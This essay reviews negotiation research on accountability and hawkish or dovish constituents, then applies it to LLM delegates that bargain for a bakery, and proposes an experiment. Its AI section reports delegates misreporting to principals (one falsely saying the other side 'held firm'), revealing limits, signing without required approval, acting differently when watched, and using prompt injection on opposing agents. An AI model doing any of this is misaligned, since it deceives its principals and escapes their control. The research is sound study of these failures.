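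Talks also rarely failed when only one side was dovish. In the integrative task, 13% of these mixed pairs deadlocked, and their average joint outcome of 1,341 points was almost the same as the 1,346 points of two dovish representatives. The doves' conciliatory approach preserved most of the joint gain, but the hawks' representative took the larger share. Benton and Druckman's 1974 experiment had produced results in the same direction.

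### Taking accountability away

Neither experiment varied accountability, since everyone could win the bonus. Aaldering and Kopelman examined accountability in the second of two online studies in which participants imagined being lawyers in a patent dispute. Their clients were a research director, two researchers and a chief executive. The other side offered $750,000 for a license, and each participant made a counteroffer and stated the lowest fee they would accept. There were nine possible fees, from $500,000 to $2.5 million. The dollar averages below assume that Aaldering and Kopelman numbered these fees from one to nine.

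In the earlier study, 284 British residents received hawkish or dovish instructions (the abstract's figure of 248 seems to be a misprint). Lawyers for hawks asked for about $1.97 million on average, and lawyers for doves for about $1.63 million. Participants who also read that a successful resolution would make future business with the other company possible asked for less. This reduction appeared mainly among the lawyers for hawks, though the evidence that the two groups responded differently is weak.

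The final study had 319 participants and three levels of accountability. In one version, participants read that pleasing the clients was important and would help the firm's reputation, and that the clients would complete a satisfaction survey. In another, they read that pleasing the clients was not so important and would not affect the firm's reputation or their own pay, and that there would be no survey. The third version mentioned none of this.

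| What participants read | How accountable they felt (1 to 7) | Lowest fee they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| High accountability | 5.50 | $1.30 million |
| Nothing about accountability | 5.19 | $1.33 million |
| Low accountability | 3.84 | $1.21 million |

People who read nothing about accountability felt nearly as accountable as those who read about the survey, and chose about the same limit. They apparently assumed that a representative has to answer to her clients. Experiments that compare accountable representatives with representatives who were told nothing about accountability may therefore underestimate its effect, because both groups feel accountable.

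Removing accountability reduced the lowest fee representatives would accept by about $115,000 compared with not mentioning accountability. If accountability had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The evidence for a difference between no accountability and high accountability was weaker, at about one time in fourteen. Accountability had no detectable effect on counteroffers. Aaldering and Kopelman wrote that representatives make more competitive offers when accountability is explicit or implicit, but only the results for the lowest acceptable fee support a claim about competitiveness. Whether the clients were hawks or doves had a larger effect, changing the lowest acceptable fee by about $150,000 and the counteroffer by more than $300,000.

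The drop in the limit did not depend on which clients the lawyer represented, which is hard to explain on the approval reading. If accountability makes representatives do what their constituents want, it should make lawyers for doves softer, and removing it should make them tougher. The result is easier to explain with dual-concern theory, according to which accountability makes people unwilling to go below their goals. A lawyer for doves might open politely because her clients asked her to, and still refuse a low fee because she would have to explain the fee to them.

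The result does not settle the matter, because each of the six combinations had only about 53 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference between lawyers for hawks and for doves. Clients who ask for a friendly negotiation still like money, so a lawyer could reasonably think that a higher fee would please them. Participants whose survey was cancelled were also told that pleasing their clients was not so important, which gave them permission to care less. A cleaner version would only cancel the survey.

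### Hawks whom the other side can see

A union worried about the influence of one loud steward could have its stewards confer first and send the negotiator a single message. No experiment here tested this, and research on foreign policy gives little reason to expect discussion alone to moderate the stewards. *Hawkish biases and group decision making* reports three large experiments on psychological biases that can make foreign policy choices more hawkish. Groups were as prone to these biases as individuals, with or without a hierarchy. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. A vote on the instructions might help the union more than a discussion, because the negotiator would at least know which faction had won.

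A hawkish faction might even help a conciliatory negotiator if the other side knew about it. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dovish leader with a hawkish opposition at home has more leverage abroad, because an adversary would rather deal with the dove again than with a hawkish successor. The adversary therefore has a reason to concede enough to keep the dove in office. Management might likewise offer 4.5% when it could have held out for 4%, if a poor deal would help the pro-strike steward replace the negotiator next spring.

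Aaldering and Kopelman's representatives of doves could not benefit from this kind of leverage because their constituents were unanimous and could not vote them out, and their opponents knew nothing about those constituents. A researcher could test the effect of such leverage by adapting Wall's 1977 design, in which the opposing constituent announces a position. The researcher would tell some management negotiators that the union's members were divided and might replace a representative who brought back too little, and see whether those negotiators offered more than the others.

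## Logging and reviewing AI negotiators

In 2022, Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not feasibly handle individually, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Such a system is an AI delegate, which negotiates for a person or organization called its principal. Newer AI delegates run on large language models (LLMs), so they can argue and make offers in ordinary language.

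An AI delegate's principal can keep a log of everything it writes, insist on approving the deal and rate the result. Similar treatment often made human representatives tougher, so it might make an AI delegate tougher too, even though the AI has no job to lose and no workmates who might call it a traitor.

Suppose a bakery uses an AI delegate to buy 100,000 cake boxes a year. The supplier offers them at 48 cents each, with payment due after 90 days. Each cent off the price saves the bakery $1,000 and costs the supplier the same amount. Paying after 30 days instead would cost the bakery $1,000 but be worth $4,000 to the supplier, which is short of cash. The delegate could offer to pay after 30 days in return for a price of 45 cents. Compared with the opening offer, this trade would leave the bakery $2,000 better off and the supplier $1,000 better off.

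### What logs, approvals and ratings correspond to

Each kind of principal review resembles something that human representatives face:

| What the bakery's manager does | Human equivalent | How it could change the delegate's bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a log of the talks | Surveillance | The delegate's instructions mention the log |
| Has to approve the deal | Accountability | The instructions mention the approval, or the delegate has to ask for it |
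| Rates the deal, and developers train on the rating | Reward | Later versions of the delegate bargain differently |

The log matches the human cases least closely, because the comparison depends on when a manager reads it. A manager who follows the log live is watching the talks, but one who opens it a month later is more like someone reading the Federal Reserve's old transcripts.

Principals can use any of these controls without the others. For example, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of people bargaining with AI assistance, included a delegate with a log but no approval step, so users could read its reasons but not veto its decisions.

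An AI delegate can respond to a review only if something in its instructions or training points to one, whereas a union negotiator knows that the members will review the deal even if nobody mentions it during the talks. Review could therefore make the delegate tougher in three ways. The delegate might infer from a mention of review that its principal wants a hard bargain. Training on principals' approvals might reward deals that look tough. Or a principal who expects to review the talks might write tougher instructions.

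No published experiment appears to have tested accountability directly, by giving AI delegates the same instructions and telling only some of them that their principals would judge the deal. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly addresses each possibility.

### What a delegate infers from a review

LLMs register signs that someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. For every model, a simple classifier given the activity from one prompt of each kind would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

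A model can recognize that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gave 35 models harmful requests under different labels. Calling a request real or graded lowered compliance by five or six percentage points, while calling it hypothetical raised compliance by as much as 30 points in a few models. But only 21 of the 140 comparisons were statistically significant. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance differed by more than one percentage point between observed and unobserved conditions in only five of 25 models.

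In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 sessions in which four copies of one model debated whether AI is conscious. The models' instructions described human evaluators, an automated auditor, an audience that would not evaluate them, or no monitoring. Over the debate, the models' vocabulary became about 24% or 25% more varied when they were told they were being monitored and evaluated, 22% with the automated auditor and 18% with the audience. The study is a rare comparison of being judged with merely being watched, but variety of vocabulary doesn't measure concessions. The differences were also modest, and each condition had only 20 sessions.

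The closest evidence from bargaining comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which reports 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. Some delegates received a written description of what their principal wanted and bargained alone. Others had a principal, played by another LLM, who advised them beforehand, answered their questions and had to consent to the deal. The opposing delegate bargained alone in both cases.

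Delegates with a principal made more demanding opening offers on average and conceded in smaller steps. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for delegates on their own. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. One principal called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum," and its delegate told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable." (Delegates with a principal may simply have heard more targets that they could exaggerate.)

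Principals who took part earned 13.7% more on average. The largest gains came in two distributive games, where the parties bargained over a single price or sum of money. In the two games that allowed trades between items, having a principal made no reliable difference.

This looks like the familiar effect of accountability. But Pan and colleagues also varied one part of the principal's role at a time, using four of the models and some of the games. They counted several kinds of misbehavior, such as misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline.

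| The principal's role | Change in payout | Misbehavior toward principal | Misbehavior toward other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.1% |
| Advises and must approve | +24.0% | 13.4% | 5.5% |
| Advises, but need not approve | +22.5% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Advises, must approve and sees the talks | +22.2% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Gives advice only at the start | +18.6% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Is present but gives no advice | +0.9% | 8.5% | 3.7% |

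Advice accounted for nearly all the gain. Removing the approval hardly changed payouts, and letting the principal see the talks did not raise them. A principal who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" earned almost nothing extra. The advice could be competitive. For example, one simulated principal told its delegate to open with a "strong but negotiable proposal."

These results count against the idea that an approval is enough to make a delegate tough, but they don't rule it out. Payouts combine the terms of a deal with the chance of getting one, so a delegate could win better terms, deadlock more often and earn the same on average. Pan and colleagues also describe giving the principal access to the talks but don't describe telling the delegate, and a delegate can't react to a reader it doesn't know about. A delegate whose principal gave no advice apparently didn't know what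 its principal valued, because in that condition it had to ask. If it still did as well as a fully informed delegate, extra toughness may have made up for the missing information.

Requiring approval had a clearer effect on honesty. Delegates misbehaved toward their principals about three times as often when they needed approval, partly because asking for it gave them another chance to misreport. In one negotiation, a principal told its delegate to counter at $42 and accept $43 only if the other side refused. The delegate accepted $43 without making the counteroffer, then reported that the other side had "held firm."

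### What training on approvals could teach

A delegate whose instructions never mention a review may still have learned from earlier reviews. Suppose developers train the bakery's delegate to make deals that managers approve. If the log shows that the delegate gave up 60 days of credit to get a price of 45 cents, 60% of the managers who read it approve. If it shows that the delegate refused to give up anything and got 47 cents, 80% approve, although the second deal is worth only half as much to the bakery.

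If a deadlock counts as a rejection, refusing to trade earns more approvals than trading as long as it leads to deadlock in fewer than one in four talks. If managers never rate deadlocked talks, and the developers leave them out of the training data, refusing looks better no matter how often it leads to deadlock.

These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have trained a negotiator on approvals from people who read its logs. Two experiments with other rewards suggest that the result would depend on the details. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an AI buyer earned more reward the lower the price it paid, and nothing for a deadlock. It soon learned to open with aggressive offers, and its talks often deadlocked between the 12th and 20th rounds of training. Because deadlocks earned nothing, by the 30th round it had learned to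 concede when a moderate deal was better than none.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found the opposite problem, with training making the model less selective about which deals it accepted. The reward for a deal's value was zero both when the model sensibly walked away and when it accepted a deal worse than walking away. Approvals could have the same effect if managers tend to approve any completed deal that comes with a polite explanation.

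The effect of training an AI negotiator on reviewers' approvals depends on what the reviewers like, and they may not want a machine to be especially tough. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged various offers in two simple games about dividing money. They considered an offer of 5, on a scale up to 10, most appropriate whether a person or an LLM acting for a person had made it. But people judging a purchase for their own company may be less generous.

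### Harder instructions from a principal who expects to review

The prospect of a review may affect the bakery manager's behavior more than her delegate's. She answers to the owner, and the log contains her instructions as well as the delegate's messages. If the deal goes badly, an instruction to be flexible about payment could look careless, while an instruction to push hard would be easy to defend. She would be in a representative's position, and could pass the pressure on to the delegate through her instructions. This is an inference, because no experiment seems to have compared the instructions people write when they expect a review with those they write when they don't.

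There is evidence that differences between principals affect the negotiations their agents conduct. In a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues, people wrote prompts for AI agents that negotiated on their behalf. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025).

Vaccaro and colleagues' competition shows what harder instructions might do. In it, 253 people wrote prompts for agents that then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. An LLM scored each prompt for warmth and for dominance, which included assertiveness and competitive tactics. Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often, and in integrative negotiations they earned more points overall. When talks ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less of the value and dominant agents got more. Dominant agents also created less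 value with the other side.

A manager who judges her delegate only on signed deals could therefore conclude that dominance works, since she wouldn't see the deals that a warmer delegate would have saved. The agent that performed best overall was prompted to analyze both sides' priorities in detail before bargaining. It reached agreement in 81% of talks and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and how the other side felt about the talks.

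*Project Deal* (2026), a trial by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that tough instructions had much less effect. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a delegate with $100 to spend. The delegates made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone once trading began. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison.

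Some employees asked for friendly bargaining and others for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive instructions did not significantly change an item's chance of selling or the price buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect of the instructions was not significant after Anthropic adjusted for asking price.

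That adjustment may remove part of the effect of tough instructions, because a high asking price can reflect a better item but can also be the toughest instruction a seller gives. There were also few employees, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The competition's organizers chose their model partly because it followed prompts faithfully. The researchers did not randomly assign tough or friendly instructions in either case, so people who wrote tough ones may have differed in other ways.

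### Buying boxes under review

The bakery still needs to supervise its delegate, despite the risk that supervision will make it tougher. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 models in 1,764 consumer negotiations with a simulated principal who could withhold consent or tighten the limits partway through. Depending on the model, delegates revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In 2% to 23%, they made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval.

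Nobody has tested the following choices by varying principal review alone. Any effect on an AI delegate's toughness is inferred from research on people and from the experiments above.

The manager could tell the delegate which concessions are welcome, for example, "Offer payment after 30 days for any price cut of two cents or more." Representatives whose constituents asked for cooperation competed less, and advice was what changed payouts in Pan and colleagues' experiment. The instruction also helps her catch errors, because any other concession in the log will stand out. However, the delegate might reveal the instruction. In Liu's benchmark, one sentence disclosing the principal's limit could erase everything the delegate would have gained. The manager should therefore name the trades she likes and leave the highest price she would pay out of the prompt.

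**Judging the method or the result.** The result is harder to judge than it seems. In two of the trial's four markets, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model, which sold the same items for $2.68 less on average and paid $2.45 more. Yet of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one market and the stronger one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker one's purchases and sales. Random rankings would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

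A price of 45 cents might please the manager whether the supplier's real limit was 45 or 42. She could learn more by asking how the delegate worked out the supplier's priorities and how it used them. She should look for the answers in the log, not in the delegate's own summary. Process accountability helped people find trades, but nobody knows whether it would help an AI delegate. Even in the condition where principals could see the talks, delegates misbehaved toward their principals about as often as before.

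Live review lets the manager stop a bad offer before the supplier accepts it. But in a 1979 study, representatives became more contentious when their constituents watched them, and each report an AI delegate makes to the manager gives it another chance to mislead her. A review after the contract takes effect comes too late to prevent a mistake. One participant in the Anthropic trial ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he owned, which a quick review before the sale would have prevented.

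The manager could let the delegate finish bargaining and then approve or reject the terms before anyone signs. If her rating will be used in training, she could wait to give it until the boxes have arrived and she knows whether the deal was good. That would give her less reason to reward a delegate for merely sounding tough.

**Setting limits on authority.** As in the wage talks, a limit on the whole package is better than separate limits on each term, which could rule out the trade at 45 cents. The manager could let the delegate sign anything that leaves the bakery at least $1,000 better off than the supplier's opening offer, counting early payment as a cost of $1,000. People who had authority to settle reached deadlock less often, even when they had to answer for the deal later. Because models often ignored required approvals, the ordering software should block the delegate from signing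 any contract outside the limit.

Giving a delegate authority becomes riskier when a company uses the same delegate many times. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, points out that automation spreads systematic errors, as well as gains, across transactions. Suppose the delegate signs 500 contracts a year, ten of them badly wrong. A manager who reads 50 logs at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Random checks are a reasonable way to discover a recurring mistake, but they would probably miss a single disloyal deal, so she should also read the log of every unusually large or expensive contract.

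Telling the supplier that a person must approve the contract could help the buyer's delegate when they are negotiating only over price, as a members' vote can help a union negotiator. But if the supplier's delegate also needs approval, both may refuse to make concessions.

Disclosure might also deter manipulation. Some negotiators hide instructions to the opposing AI in their messages, a technique called prompt injection. In Liu's tests of the technique, models followed the instructions in 5% to 57% of episodes. The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used it to extract the other side's position. A supplier who expects a person to read the log has more reason to avoid prompt injection. But the supplier could also start writing for that reader, for example by making a generous-sounding offer that the delegate has to refuse. The manager would do best to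 disclose that she must approve the deal without revealing what she would approve.

### An experiment on logging and approval

A researcher could test these inferences by giving every delegate the same information and instructions, apart from a short notice about the review. There would be four versions:

| | The deal takes effect at once | The manager must approve and rate the deal |
|---|---|---|
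| **Nobody reads the talks** | No review | Approval only |
| **The manager reads the talks** | Log only | Log and approval |

The version with only a log would test the case missing from the research on people, in which the audience doesn't judge the negotiator. A researcher can ensure that the opinions of people who read the log never reach the AI delegate or its later versions, and can say so in the notice.

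Within each version, the manager would tell a third of the delegates to win and a third that she wants a settlement, and give the rest no preference. If the approval reading holds for AI delegates, having to get approval should make them tougher when she wants to win and softer when she wants a settlement. How they behave when she gives no preference would indicate what they assume she wants by default. If dual-concern theory fits them better, having to get approval should make them accept fewer poor deals whatever she asked for.

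Half the talks would cover only the price of the boxes, and half would include payment terms. In some talks, the supplier's costs would be so high that the bakery should walk away, which would help distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. The researcher would record opening offers, concessions, threats, false claims about limits, deadlocks, the joint outcome and errors in the delegate's reports. The opposing delegate would know nothing about the notices and should bargain in the same style throughout. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers can set an AI agent's warmth and dominance in small steps and hold them steady over many negotiations.

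A researcher would need about 690 talks in each of the two groups compared to detect a rise in deadlocks from 10% to 15%. They would need about 5,500 talks across the four versions to detect that the approval raises deadlocks by five percentage points more with a log than without one. This is feasible, since Pan and colleagues ran twice as many. But 1,000 talks by one model reading one notice are a little like 1,000 talks by the same person, so the researcher would also need many models and several wordings of each notice.

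Each model should also be compared with itself, with and without review, because models differ widely even when nobody reviews them. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) scored how rigidly negotiators held their positions. People scored between .64 and .72, one model playing a buyer scored .008, and another playing a seller scored .74.

To find out whether principals pass on the pressure, the researcher would recruit people to write the instructions and tell a random half that they would have to read the log and justify the deal to the bakery's owner. Delegates would then negotiate with each set of instructions under each of the four notices. If instructions from people who expected a review produced more deadlocks even when the notice didn't mention a review, the principals would be passing on the pressure. If delegates with identical instructions bargained differently depending on the notice, they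 would be responding to the review directly.

Testing how training affects toughness would require three copies of the same model. One would train on approvals from people who read the whole log, another on approvals from people who saw only the terms, and the third on how much money each deal was worth to the bakery. All three would then negotiate with no notice of a review. If the copy trained on whole logs deadlocked most, the approvals had probably taught it to look tough. The raters would have to judge deadlocked talks as well, or that copy might never learn that holding out can lose the bakery a deal.
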